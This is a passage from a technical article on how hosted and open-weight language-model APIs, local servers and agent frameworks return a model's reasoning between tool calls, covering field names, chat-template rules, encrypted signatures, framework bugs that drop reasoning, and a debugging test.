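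A client can return the items in two ways. In the first, OpenAI stores them, and the client sends the new tool result with `previous_response_id`, the identifier of the last response. The server then retrieves the rest. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, but it also offers a conversation object whose items do not expire after 30 days. This method means the client sends less data and has fewer chances to make mistakes, but it does not save on input tokens, because OpenAI bills all the earlier input in the chain with each request.

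The second way is for clients that do not want OpenAI to store their data, or whose organisation has an agreement ruling out storage. The client sets `store` to false, receives the reasoning items in encrypted form, and returns them with the rest of the history. OpenAI's server decrypts them for the next response. Older code had to request the encrypted content through the `include` parameter, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* says the API now returns it by default.

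In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user tried to get the encrypted reasoning for a response that OpenAI had already stored, and the API rejected the request. The user needed a copy outside the server to move a conversation to another project and to resume conversations after 30 days. OpenAI may have changed this since.

This API can return an error when a reasoning item is omitted. In another forum thread, *Responses API*, a user's request failed because it contained a function call without its "required" reasoning item. A user there explains that a reasoning model returns the two as a pair. The thread also reports that sending only a reasoning item's identifier fails when storage is off. These reports come from users of earlier versions, but they suggest a stricter rule than in Claude's adaptive mode, which can accept a tool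 call without accompanying thinking.

For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI asks clients to preserve both the reasoning and a field called `phase`, which marks each visible message as commentary or final answer. Without this field, the model may treat a remark it made before a tool call as its final answer and stop early.

### From the current turn to all turns

OpenAI's older models received reasoning only from the current user turn. OpenAI's documentation confused people on this point. In *Responses API Context Management*, a forum user quotes one page as saying that clients can discard older reasoning items unless they are responding to a function call. A separate OpenAI tutorial said that the model would not receive items from older turns "even if developers send them". The two statements are compatible, because a client could return all reasoning items and the server would ignore those from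 before the last user message.

OpenAI's tutorial *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written for o3 and o4-mini, argued that access to previous reasoning items made these models more capable and cheaper to run. Under the rule at the time, this could apply only within a tool loop.

GPT-5.6 changed how much earlier reasoning the model sees by default, which the `reasoning.context` setting controls. `current_turn` includes only the reasoning since the last user message, while `all_turns` also includes any available reasoning from earlier user turns. `auto` selects the model's default, which is `all_turns` for GPT-5.6 and `current_turn` for earlier models. OpenAI says it made the change to improve quality over several turns and make better use of the cache. It recommends `all_turns` while the goals and assumptions of a task stay the same, and `current_turn` once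 the earlier reasoning is no longer relevant.

Some earlier models could already do this on request. *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* describes a user's test in which GPT-5.4 accepted `all_turns` and GPT-5.2 rejected it. The GPT-6 guide lists the feature as supported but does not name a default. The API reports the mode it used in the response's `reasoning.context` field.

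`all_turns` cannot restore reasoning that the client has discarded. The client has to continue with `previous_response_id` or return the earlier items itself. An application that saves only visible messages and rebuilds the history from them gets no benefit from the new default.

GPT-6 supports mid-turn steering, which lets a user send corrections while the model is still working. If a correction counted as a new user message, the older `current_turn` rule would remove the reasoning about the unfinished task. That would be a reason to keep more reasoning, though OpenAI does not mention it.

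### gpt-oss and the Harmony format

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models whose reasoning anyone can read. Their message format, Harmony, serves as a chat template and divides the model's output into channels. Raw reasoning goes into the analysis channel, function calls into the commentary channel and the answer into the final channel.

OpenAI tells implementers that if the model's last message was a tool call, the next prompt should contain all the analysis messages since the previous final answer. Once the model has written a new final answer, later prompts should leave out the analysis messages from before it, though the function calls can stay.

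In an ordinary conversation this works like the MiniMax-M2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 templates, but Harmony drops reasoning when the model finishes an answer, whereas the other two drop it when the user sends a message. If the user interrupts the weather agent after the date call to ask for the forecast in Fahrenheit, M2's template would remove the reasoning about the date, but Harmony's rules would keep it because the model has not given a final answer yet.

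Many people would serve these models through Chat Completions, so OpenAI had to address that format. It asked implementers to follow the convention of OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, and return the raw reasoning in a field named `reasoning`. The client sends the field back, and the server applies the Harmony rules. For the Responses API, OpenAI added a readable `content` field to reasoning items.

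OpenAI says the raw reasoning is available for analysis and safety research, and that it also matters for tool calls, which the model can make in the middle of its reasoning. It advises implementers not to show the reasoning to end users because it may contain harmful content or reveal private instructions. OpenAI enforces this on its hosted models but cannot do so with gpt-oss.

### Google's thought signatures

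Google's Gemini models use a design close to Anthropic's. The API attaches an encrypted "thought signature" to parts of the model's output, and the client sends each signature back in the same part. Returning signatures was optional for Gemini 2.5. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it made this compulsory for function calls in the current turn, and the API returned a 400 error if one of those signatures was missing. When the model made several calls in parallel, only the first carried a signature, so a client that reordered the calls could break the request. Histories from other models have no signatures, so Google documented a placeholder value that lets the request pass the check but doesn't restore any reasoning.

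### Open and closed handling compared

| | Open-weight models | Anthropic | OpenAI's Responses API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the reasoning | The client, as plain text | The client, in encrypted blocks | OpenAI, for 30 days by default, or the client in encrypted items |
| Who can read it | The client and whoever runs the model | Anthropic; the client can get a summary | OpenAI; the client can get a summary |
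| Who can edit it | Anyone who holds the history | The client can omit blocks but not alter them | The client can omit or return items but cannot read the encrypted content |
| Moving to another provider in mid-session | Possible | Only visible text, tool calls and results can move | Only visible text, tool calls and results can move |
| Moving to another model | Possible, but the new model's template may drop it | Between certain models; the server drops the rest | Within OpenAI, depends on the model and its `reasoning.context` setting |
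| Error if reasoning is missing | From DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's APIs; not from most templates | For altered blocks and some gaps; a complete omission can pass | Users report one for a function call without its reasoning item |
| Who decides what the model sees | The client and the template | Anthropic's server, with an override for the client | OpenAI's server, with a setting for the client |

Reasoning passed between tool calls is easier to inspect with an open-weight model. If an agent keeps reopening a file it had ruled out, the developer can run the chat template and check whether the finished prompt still includes the reasoning for ruling it out. With Claude or GPT, the developer can confirm that a reasoning block or item was sent back, but cannot read its contents or see the prompt the server built.

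The closed APIs report some of what they do with earlier reasoning. Anthropic's can list the thinking blocks it dropped, and OpenAI's returns the context mode it applied. The scripts for M2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 give no such notice, so the closed APIs may give more warning to a developer who never looks at the finished prompt.

Plain text also allows the client to change what the model appears to have thought. The client can use this to shorten a long passage or delete a password. But faulty software, or someone with access to the stored history, can also insert a conclusion that the model never reached, and the template will print it between think tags as the model's own. Anthropic's signature prevents such insertions but makes legitimate edits clumsy. Anthropic says that to remove a secret from a Claude conversation, the client must also remove every thinking block after the first place where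 the secret appears, because any of them might repeat it. The model then continues without that reasoning.

The clearest advantage of open models is portability. If a company hosting GLM-5.3 goes offline during a task, the client can send the whole history, including the reasoning, to another host of the same model. Claude's reasoning blocks can in some cases move between Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that resell it, subject to the account rule. Another company's model can't use them, so an agent that falls back from Claude to GLM passes on a list of its actions without the reasoning behind them.

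Switching back to Claude is easier. Another provider's model can take a turn in the middle of a Claude conversation, and Claude's earlier thinking remains valid as long as the client appends the new turn as ordinary text and tool calls. The prefix check still passes because the history before each of Claude's thinking blocks is unchanged.

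## Returning the reasoning correctly through an API or a local server

With an open-weight model, the client usually holds the only copy of the reasoning once a response has ended. To get that reasoning into the next prompt, the client has to:

1. find the field in which the server delivers the reasoning;
2. append the complete assistant message to the history, followed by the tool result;
3. when streaming, join the reasoning pieces of each response into one unedited string;
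4. save the reasoning with the session, so that a resumed session still has it.

Anyone who runs the model locally also has to set up the server to separate the reasoning from the answer and pass the reasoning back to the chat template.

### Finding the reasoning in the response

The quickest way to find the reasoning field is to send one request that leads to a tool call and print the full response. Client libraries can hide the field. According to vLLM, OpenAI's Python library does not officially support the `reasoning` field in streamed output. The library still lets extra fields through, so the code can check whether the field is present.

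Hosts of the same model may return its reasoning under different field names. Z.ai returns GLM-4.7's reasoning as `reasoning_content`, while Cerebras, a chip company that also hosts the model, streams it as `reasoning`. SGLang follows DeepSeek and uses `reasoning_content`. vLLM dropped that name, so a client written for an older release may get no reasoning from that field after an upgrade.

According to OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*, a client can return reasoning to the gateway in two forms. A plain-text `reasoning` string is enough for most open models. Models with encrypted or summarised reasoning need `reasoning_details`, an array whose entries contain text, a summary or encrypted data. OpenRouter also has an `exclude` option, which lets the model reason but leaves the reasoning out of the response, so a client that sets it in a tool loop has no reasoning to send back.

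MiniMax has changed which field holds the reasoning. According to its *OpenAI SDK* guide, models from M2 to M3 put their reasoning inside `content`, between think tags, by default. If the client sets `reasoning_split` to true, the reasoning arrives in `reasoning_details` and `reasoning_content` instead. The newer M4 and M3.1-Flash models return it in `reasoning_content`.

A client should normally send the reasoning back under the field name it arrived with. OpenRouter treats `reasoning_content` as an alias for `reasoning`, and so does LocalAI, a program for running models on one's own hardware, according to LocalAI's *Interleaved Thinking with Tool Calls*. But the message schema in Fireworks' *Create Chat Completion* lists only `reasoning_content` and forbids additional fields, so a message with a `reasoning` field should fail validation. A more lenient server could ignore the unknown field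 without returning an error.

| Where the reasoning arrives | Servers | What the client returns |
|---|---|---|
| `reasoning_content` | DeepSeek, Z.ai, SiliconFlow, Fireworks AI, SGLang; MiniMax for M4 and M3.1-Flash | The string |
| `reasoning` | vLLM, Cerebras, LocalAI, OpenRouter | The string |
| `reasoning_details` | OpenRouter; MiniMax for M2 to M3 with `reasoning_split` | The whole array, in order |
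| Think tags in `content` | MiniMax for M2 to M3 by default | `content` with its tags |
| `thinking` blocks | Anthropic-compatible APIs, including those of DeepSeek, MiniMax and LocalAI | The whole `content` array |

### Appending the whole message

In Python, `messages.append(response.choices[0].message)` adds the model's whole message to the history in the OpenAI-compatible form, including the visible text, the reasoning and the tool calls. Fireworks AI recommends this over building the message by hand, because a hand-built message can leave out fields. Code written for models without reasoning typically copies only `role`, `content` and `tool_calls`, so the reasoning is lost. The sample in vLLM's *Interleaved Thinking* copies the reasoning and the tool calls but omits `content`, so any text the model wrote to the user before the call would be missing from the history.

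The assistant message has to come before the tool result. The table below shows the history for the Hangzhou weather question after the second tool call, just before the client requests the forecast. The call identifiers are shortened, and the part that clients most often leave out is in bold.

| Message | OpenAI-compatible form | Anthropic-compatible form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `user`: the question about Hangzhou | `user`: the same question |
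| 1 | `assistant`: **`reasoning_content` (the date comes first)**, `content` (a sentence to the user), `tool_calls` (`get_date`, ID `call_A`) | `assistant`: **`thinking` block**, `text` block, `tool_use` block with ID `call_A` |
| 2 | `tool`: `2026-04-19`, with `tool_call_id` set to `call_A` | `user`: `tool_result` block with `tool_use_id` set to `call_A` |
| 3 | `assistant`: **`reasoning_content` (tomorrow is 20 April)**, empty `content`, `tool_calls` (`get_weather`, ID `call_B`) | `assistant`: **`thinking` block**, `tool_use` block with ID `call_B` |
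| 4 | `tool`: the weather, with `tool_call_id` set to `call_B` | `user`: `tool_result` block with `tool_use_id` set to `call_B` |

Written out as a Python dictionary, message 3 looks like this in the OpenAI-compatible form:

```python
{
    "role": "assistant",
    "content": "",
    "reasoning_content": "Today is 2026-04-19, so ...",  # most often left out
    "tool_calls": [{
        "id": "call_B",
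        "type": "function",
        "function": {
            "name": "get_weather",
            "arguments": '{"location": "Hangzhou", "date": "2026-04-20"}',
        },
    }],
}
```

The Anthropic-compatible form puts everything in one list:

```python
{
    "role": "assistant",
    "content": [
        {"type": "thinking",                             # most often left out
         "thinking": "Today is 2026-04-19, so ...",
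         "signature": "..."},                            # if the server sent one
        {"type": "tool_use",
         "id": "call_B",
         "name": "get_weather",
         "input": {"location": "Hangzhou", "date": "2026-04-20"}},
    ],
}
```

The arguments are a JSON string in the first form and an ordinary object in the second. A client that converts between the two forms has to translate the arguments as well as move the reasoning.

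DeepSeek's *Using the Anthropic API* also requires the message straight after a tool call to have the user role and contain a result for every call, with all the results before any text. DeepSeek ignores the `is_error` flag, so a client should describe a failed call in the text of the result. If the client omits the thinking, DeepSeek's server may be able to recover it from the tool-call IDs, but DeepSeek tells developers not to rely on this. If the server needs the thinking and can't recover it, the request fails with a 400 error.

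Servers differ in how they handle empty fields. Hugging Face's chat program, chat-ui, omits `content` when a tool call has no visible text, because some servers reject an empty string there, according to the change note *Preserve reasoning and replay tool history across turns*. Fireworks requires `content` in every message but allows it to be null. MiniMax says M3.1-Flash sometimes makes a simple tool call without thinking first, in which case the response has no reasoning field. The client should check for the field before reading it and append the message either way, without inventing the missing reasoning. It should also keep an empty `reasoning_content` from DeepSeek's API, because deleting the field can cause an error.

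### Joining streamed pieces

A streaming server can deliver the reasoning, the visible text and the tool calls in small pieces. Z.ai's sample code joins the pieces of `reasoning_content` into one string and the pieces of `content` into another, and it uses each tool call's index to put the fragments of its arguments together. After the stream ends, the code builds the assistant message from the reasoning, text and tool calls and appends it to the history. Cerebras streams GLM-4.7's reasoning token by token but sends each tool call as a single piece.

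Joining the streamed pieces of reasoning works only if each one contains just the new text. MiniMax's sample code for M3 with `reasoning_split` treats each piece as the complete text so far and prints only the part it hasn't already received. Code that joined these pieces would send the opening words of the reasoning back to the model dozens of times. Printing the first few pieces shows which kind the server sends. According to SGLang's *Reasoning Parser*, a client can avoid the problem by setting `stream_reasoning` to false, which makes SGLang hold the reasoning back and send it in one piece.

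SiliconFlow's rule against changing the reasoning also forbids merging or splitting segments. A client can join the streamed pieces of one response because they belong to the same segment, but it must keep the reasoning from messages 1 and 3 separate because each passage belongs before its own tool call. If the client trims blank lines for display, it should trim a copy, because trimming the stored version changes the prompt and can prevent the server from reusing its prefix cache.

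With OpenRouter's `reasoning_details`, the client has to concatenate the array entries in the order they arrive. With an Anthropic-compatible API, the client assembles each content block from the data between its start and end events. DeepSeek considers a response incomplete if the connection closes before the `message_stop` event. It is safest to discard that partial response and repeat the request, rather than store incomplete reasoning as if it were complete.

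### Saving the reasoning with the session

A client that returns reasoning correctly while running can still lose it on restart if it keeps the full messages in memory but saves only the text the user saw to its database. The saved session needs the tool results and the assistant messages as the client would send them, including reasoning, tool calls and call IDs. In the Anthropic-compatible format, this means saving the whole content array, including signatures.

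After the change mentioned above, chat-ui kept the reasoning on each message that contained a tool call within a tool loop. For later user turns, it rebuilt past assistant messages from the tool activity saved in the database, so the history included the calls as well as the final answers.

If a saved session is missing reasoning, the effect depends on the model's rule for old reasoning. A MiniMax-M2 session that stopped after a finished answer loses nothing, but one that stopped between a tool call and its result needs the saved reasoning to continue. A DeepSeek V4 session with tools needs all of its earlier reasoning, and if any is missing, the first request after the restart may return an error.

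### Setting up vLLM and SGLang

On a local server, the operator has to check the reasoning parser and the chat template separately, because a correct parser does not guarantee that the reasoning will be included in the model's next prompt.

For MiniMax-M2 with tools, vLLM's guide to interleaved thinking sets both `--reasoning-parser` and `--tool-call-parser` to `minimax_m2` and adds `--enable-auto-tool-choice`. vLLM's general page on reasoning lists a different reasoning parser, `minimax_m2_append_think`, but `minimax_m2` looks better for a tool loop. NVIDIA's guide to its own serving software, *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)*, lists the similarly named `minimax_append_think` as deprecated for M2 with tools. It recommends `minimax_m2` because that parser separates the reasoning and passes the tool calls on to the tool parser.

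A parser that doesn't match the model can leave the client with no reasoning to return. *GLM 4.7-FP8 Reasoning Start Issues?*, a thread on vLLM's forum, attributes an empty reasoning field to GLM-4.7 sometimes omitting the opening think tag that the `glm45` parser expected. vLLM's setup guide *GLM 5* uses a newer `glm47` reasoning parser, which requires vLLM 0.24.0 or later. However, vLLM's *GLM 5.3* goes back to `glm45` for reasoning and uses `glm47` only for tool calls, so looking up the parser for the exact model is safer than guessing from the version number.

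vLLM does accept returned reasoning, judging by its own M2 example, which adds the `reasoning` field to the assistant message before the tool result. M2's template reads `reasoning_content`, so vLLM has to translate the name before it runs the template, a step that its guides don't describe. An automated answer in the forum thread *can we preserve reasoning state across turns for multi-turn conversations for gpt-oss* says that vLLM accepts either name for gpt-oss and puts the reasoning back into the prompt, after a fix to code that had dropped it twice. This is weaker evidence than a documented rule. Returning the field as `reasoning` at least matches vLLM's published example.

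SGLang's documentation explains how its parser interprets responses but not what the server does with reasoning that the client sends back. The best evidence that SGLang passes it to the template is that Z.ai, when it released GLM-4.7, named SGLang as the only local server that supported preserved thinking. That feature could not work if the template never received the old `reasoning_content`. If the client sets `separate_reasoning` to false, SGLang instead returns the raw output, including the reasoning tags, in `content`, where M2's template can find the reasoning when the client sends it back. LocalAI's documentation is the most explicit of the three, stating that LocalAI reads returned reasoning back into the model's context in both the OpenAI-compatible and Anthropic-compatible forms.

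A GLM-5.1 configuration for SGLang, reproduced by Tabbit, uses `chat_template_kwargs` to set `enable_thinking` to true and `clear_thinking` to false for coding agents. In vLLM, the operator can set defaults for every client with `--default-chat-template-kwargs`, but a client's own settings override them. vLLM silently removes at least some settings that a template does not declare, so a misspelled name may have no effect.

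According to vLLM, DeepSeek-V4-Pro doesn't reason unless `enable_thinking` is set to true. vLLM does this automatically if the client specifies a `reasoning_effort` of low, medium or high.

### Controls on hosted models

A hosted API may have its own control for old reasoning instead of exposing the template's. Fireworks has `reasoning_history`, whose values `disabled`, `interleaved` and `preserved` match the three common rules. The setting changes only the prompt and does not stop the model from reasoning. If the client leaves it unset, Fireworks uses the model's default. A client should not choose `disabled` for a tool loop, because it also removes the current loop's reasoning.

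On Fireworks, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 accept only `disabled` and `interleaved`, while GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.2 also accept `preserved` and default to `interleaved`. Clients that use the Anthropic-style `thinking` parameter can add `"keep": "all"` to get the same result as `preserved`.

Fireworks' documentation is less clear for DeepSeek V4. Its API reference lists `interleaved` as the only value for V4, which would drop reasoning from earlier user turns. But according to its training guide, V4's format keeps that reasoning whenever a conversation includes tools, as DeepSeek's own script does. The label in the API reference may just be imprecise, but the client has no setting to override it. A developer who needs certainty can run DeepSeek's script on the client and send the finished prompt in `prompt_token_ids`, so that Fireworks skips its own template.

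GLM hosts mostly keep the name `clear_thinking` but put it in different places:

| Host or server | Where the client sets it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Inside the `thinking` object | Depends on the model and endpoint |
| Cerebras | As a parameter of the request itself | True for GLM-4.7: removes old reasoning |
| FriendliAI | Inside `chat_template_kwargs` | GLM-5.3 keeps old reasoning |
| vLLM and SGLang | Inside `chat_template_kwargs` | The template's own default |
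| Fireworks | Through `reasoning_history` instead | `interleaved` for GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.2 |

Hosts can use different defaults for the same model. According to Fireworks, GLM-5.3's template keeps old reasoning by default, and FriendliAI, another hosting company, uses the same default. Z.ai's standard endpoint removes old reasoning. A client that moves between these hosts should set the value explicitly, where each host reads it.

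### Choosing an interface

The OpenAI-compatible Chat Completions format works with the widest range of models and servers, and with most existing agent code, but reasoning is an unofficial addition that goes by several names. A week after M2's release, MiniMax (2025) blamed the format for many of the faulty M2 integrations it had seen, because the standard API had no way to pass reasoning back.

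The Anthropic-compatible format has a defined place for reasoning, so the client does not need to know which extra field a host has chosen. The client returns one array, which records the order of thinking, text and tool calls. MiniMax recommends this interface in its guide to M3.1-Flash, but it wrote in its post about M2 that many applications omitted the thinking blocks even when they used this format.

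MiniMax's Anthropic-compatible API currently supports only M3.1-Flash and M3, although an earlier version of MiniMax's guide also listed M2 to M2.7. An M4 client therefore has to use the OpenAI-compatible API. LocalAI sends thinking blocks only if the request turns on `thinking`, and some of its streamed responses lack them even then. It attaches a made-up signature to the blocks because local models don't produce real ones. It doesn't check signatures when the blocks come back.

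DeepSeek's version is useful for running tools built for Claude. It sends requests for models whose names begin with `claude-opus` to V4-Pro and requests for other Claude models to `deepseek-flash`, so a developer can often switch by changing only the address and the API key. It may also recover missing thinking.

If the think tags stay in `content`, no software along the way has to support a special reasoning field. This suits a simple client that stores each message exactly as received. A separate field is safer for a chat program that shows answers to people, because the program can hide the reasoning without editing the text it will later send back.

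## How agent frameworks lose the reasoning and how to detect it

An agent framework, the client software that runs the tool loop, can lose a model's reasoning at several steps between receiving a response and sending it back. The framework converts the response into its own message format, stores it, sometimes shortens the history, and then converts everything into the format of the provider that receives the next request. A gateway may then translate the request again, which can also drop the reasoning.

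### Message formats with no place for reasoning

Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, lost DeepSeek's reasoning because its format for assistant messages had fields for text and tool calls but none for reasoning. Zed's code skipped thinking blocks when building a request, and DeepSeek's API then rejected the request with a 400 error. In December 2025, *Fix DeepSeek Reasoner tool-call handling and add reasoning_content support* (König and Brandt) added the missing field and changed the code to attach the thinking to the assistant message that follows it.

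LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, stored the reasoning but didn't send it back. In the forum thread *Missing `reasoning_content` field*, a user shows an assistant message with its reasoning under `additional_kwargs`, a field for extra data from the provider. DeepSeek expects the reasoning next to `content`, but LangChain's DeepSeek code builds its requests with functions inherited from its OpenAI code, which omit the reasoning stored in `additional_kwargs`. yurekami (2025) proposed a change that copies the reasoning to the right place, but there is no sign that LangChain merged it. A separate package, described in PyPI's *LangChain integration package for DeepSeek chat models*, does pass the reasoning back.

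Cursor, another code editor, lets people use DeepSeek with their own API key. These requests go through Cursor's servers, which don't store `reasoning_content`. A Cursor employee explains in *Deepseek-v4-pro error report* that the first tool call usually works but the next step fails. The first request has no earlier reasoning to leave out, so the error appears only when Cursor returns the tool result. This is probably also why a user in *The deepseek-v4-pro api cannot be used normally* could ask V4-Pro simple questions but got an error when the model had to read project code. Cursor's staff first said they were tracking the problem, and later that they had no plans for a built-in fix anytime soon. Updating the editor doesn't help, because the fault is on Cursor's servers.

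In *Will n8n release an official fix for DeepSeek tool calls soon?*, Nguyen reports the same error whenever an agent in n8n, a workflow automation program, uses DeepSeek with tools. Agno, an agent framework, dropped the reasoning of models from Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, until a release on 27 July 2026, according to Agno's *Keep Moonshot reasoning intact across turns* (2026).

A framework that returns reasoning correctly to one provider may still lose it with another. Zed's fix changed only its DeepSeek code. Roo Code, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, has a `preserveReasoning` flag for individual models. One change, listed with a fix by hannesrudolph (2025), turned the flag on for MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 Thinking on Amazon's Bedrock service. Both Zed and Roo Code had fixed their DeepSeek errors by the end of 2025, but Xiaomi's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn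 Conversations for Agent Products*, from around May 2026, lists both among eleven products affected when using its MiMo models. TRAE is also on the list, although one of the Cursor users had found that DeepSeek V4-Pro worked without problems in that editor.

### Gateways and changes of provider

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives clients access to many providers through OpenAI's Chat Completions format. According to LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'*, the gateway passes on Claude's thinking in an extra field, `thinking_blocks`. Clients such as LibreChat and Open WebUI ignore this field because OpenAI's format doesn't define it, so they send tool results back without the thinking blocks and Anthropic's API returns a 400 error.

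LiteLLM recommends a setting called `modify_params` that avoids the error. When the gateway finds a tool call without its thinking blocks, it turns thinking off for that request. A client that never returns the blocks will trigger this at every later step of the tool loop. In the weather conversation, Claude would think before asking for the date, then call the weather tool and write the forecast without thinking at all. The user has asked for thinking and sees no error. (In adaptive mode, the loss can be silent even without this setting.)

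When a session moves from Claude to DeepSeek, another LiteLLM setting, `drop_params`, removes Claude's thinking blocks, which DeepSeek can't decrypt. LiteLLM's example is a single question without tools, though. If the session contains tool calls, DeepSeek may reject it because Claude's messages have no `reasoning_content`.

yxlao (2026), in *DeepSeek Cursor Proxy*, takes a different approach. This small program sits between Cursor and DeepSeek, saves the reasoning from each response, and puts it back into later requests. After a switch of model it may have no saved reasoning for the earlier messages. It then removes the history it can't repair, continues from the latest user request, and adds a notice to the next response. The model loses the old tool results as well, so it may have to read the same files again, but the user at least knows that something is missing.

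### History compaction

When a conversation becomes too long for the model's context, many agents replace the older messages with a summary. In Roo Code, the summary was an assistant message with no `reasoning_content`, so DeepSeek's API rejected the first request that included it. Roo Code had already tried to preserve reasoning in the summary, but only when the message also contained tool calls.

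hannesrudolph fixed this on 23 December 2025. Every summary now has a synthetic reasoning block, and Roo Code also keeps the real reasoning that belongs to any tool calls it carries over. The synthetic block satisfies the API but contains nothing that the model thought. What the model knows about its older reasoning now depends on the summary.

Terminus-2, the reference agent of the Harbor evaluation framework, takes more trouble over its summaries. Harbor's *Terminus-2* describes three steps, which by default start when fewer than 8,000 tokens of context remain:

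1. One model call summarises the full history.
2. A second call sees only the summary and asks about important information that is missing from it.
3. A third call answers those questions from the history.

The agent continues with the task description, the summary, the questions and the answers. In the earlier example of a model looking for a bug, the second call might produce a question about why the model never opened the other file. The third call can produce the answer only if the history still contains the reasoning for ruling that file out, which it won't if the framework strips reasoning at each step.

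### Tool results sent as user messages

A client that sends tool results in messages with the user role can lose the reasoning even if it returns all of it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* names Roo Code and Terminus as frameworks that worked this way. They described the tools in the prompt, read the model's commands from its text and sent the results back as user messages.

If the date in the weather conversation comes back as a user message, V3.2's script treats it as a new question and deletes the reasoning that led to the date call. The same happens when the weather result comes back. R1's old rule therefore applies throughout the task, and MiniMax-M2's template would have the same effect. DeepSeek recommended using V3.2 without thinking in frameworks that return tool results this way.

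DeepSeek's own benchmark results show the practical problem but don't measure the size of the loss. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, V3.2 scored 46.4 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with thinking on, and 39.3 in Terminus with thinking off. Because both the framework and the thinking mode differ, the results don't show how much each contributes to the 7.1-point gap. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, scores stayed between 72 and 74 across several frameworks, including Roo Code, and with thinking off.

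Roo Code has largely moved away from this design. In version 3.36.9, Roo Code (2025) made native tool calls, which use the API's own tool messages, the default for ten more providers. The next day, 17 December, version 3.36.10 added native tool calls and interleaved thinking for DeepSeek's reasoning model (Roo Code, 2025). The company reports that all tool calls succeeded in its internal tests and that the score on longer runs rose to 93.4%, but it doesn't give the earlier score. Users could still choose the older text-based tools, which would presumably bring the problem back.

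Terminus-2 still appears to have it. Harbor describes the history as pairs of user and assistant messages, with no separate tool messages.

DeepSeek V4 still loses reasoning when a framework describes its tools only in ordinary text. Such a framework sends no tool definitions, so V4's script treats the whole task as a chat and discards reasoning at each new user message, as Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* describes for conversations without tools. GLM-4.7 and later models can keep the reasoning if the client sets `clear_thinking` to false.

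### Errors, silent losses and the empty string

The server often determines whether anyone notices the loss. DeepSeek's API rejects a request without `reasoning_content`, which reveals a faulty client on the second step of its first task. A self-hosted copy of V4 continues without the reasoning and without an error.

| Case | What the user sees | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Zed with DeepSeek | 400 error | Fixed in December 2025 |
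| LangChain with DeepSeek | 400 error | Fix proposed in December 2025; separate package available |
| Cursor with the user's own DeepSeek key | 400 error | No built-in fix planned; community proxies available |
| n8n with DeepSeek | 400 error | No fix at the time of Nguyen's post |
| Roo Code after compaction, with DeepSeek | 400 error | Fixed on 23 December 2025 |
| Chat Completions clients with Claude, through LiteLLM | 400 error in manual mode; nothing with `modify_params` | Clients have to return `thinking_blocks` |
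| Roo Code, tool results as user messages | Nothing | Native tool calls for DeepSeek since 17 December 2025 |
| Terminus, tool results as user messages | Nothing | Apparently unchanged in Terminus-2 |

Adding an empty `reasoning_content` string to every assistant message that lacks one is a popular way to stop the DeepSeek error, and ClawHub recommends it as the smallest fix, but it doesn't restore the missing reasoning. DeepSeek's server has no other source for that reasoning in an ordinary Chat Completions request. The model's input therefore contains the date tool call and the date it returned but no reasoning, just as if the client had stripped it.

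The empty-string workaround can make the problem worse because it removes the only warning. A developer who sees the error disappear may conclude that the client now works. The model may also imitate the history, which contains a series of tool calls with no reasoning before them, despite the instruction in V4's prompt to reason fully before every call. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Sending back an empty string is correct when the model itself returned one. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, removed thinking blocks that had no text and so lost the reasoning field altogether. yurekami's proposal for LangChain sends the stored reasoning if there is any and an empty string otherwise. yxlao's proxy restores reasoning for clients that have already lost the text. It stores each reasoning passage in a local database, looks it up by the tool call's ID and other details of the message, and restores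 the exact original string, which also lets DeepSeek reuse its prefix cache.

### Claude Code's cleared thinking

The best-documented case of an agent framework silently losing reasoning involves a closed model. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code resumes a session that has been idle for more than an hour. By then the prefix cache has expired, so the server has to process the whole history again. The change was meant to reduce that processing by clearing the older thinking once and then returning to normal.

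Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that made Claude Code lose earlier reasoning. Claude Code used the `clear_thinking_20251015` setting to keep only the most recent thinking block, but it didn't turn the setting off after the first request, so the API discarded all but the latest block on every request for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message during a tool loop, Claude lost even the reasoning from the current task.

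Users complained that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Claude Code's request to remove the thinking was valid, so it produced no error. The constant changes to the history also prevented the server from reusing its prefix cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The fault affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April, in version 2.1.101. It had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which tests rarely include. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed thinking also hid the fault in most command-line sessions, even when Anthropic's staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7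 found the fault but Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic published no measurement of how much the lost thinking harmed Claude's work. Users' complaints from those weeks are a poor measure of the harm, because Claude Code's default reasoning effort was also lower from 4 March to 7 April, and many users noticed that too.

### Finding where the reasoning disappears

A direct test is to print the prompt that the model receives and search it for a phrase from the first step's reasoning. The test needs a tool loop with at least three steps and no new user message in between, because many templates drop old reasoning when a user message arrives. For a model with an ordinary chat template, Hugging Face's Transformers library can turn a logged request into the prompt:

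```python
# messages and tools come from a logged request in the middle of a tool loop
prompt = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
    messages,
    tools=tools,
    tokenize=False,
    add_generation_prompt=True,
)
print("then call the weather function" in prompt)
```

The phrase has to appear only in the reasoning. In DeepSeek's weather example, the first step's reasoning is "I need to get tomorrow's date first, then call the weather function." The words "tomorrow's date" would be a bad choice because the model also writes them in its visible message to the user, and so would a date such as 2026-04-20, because it is in the arguments of the weather call. The phrase should also come from the first step, not the latest one, because the fault in Claude Code usually left the latest reasoning in place.

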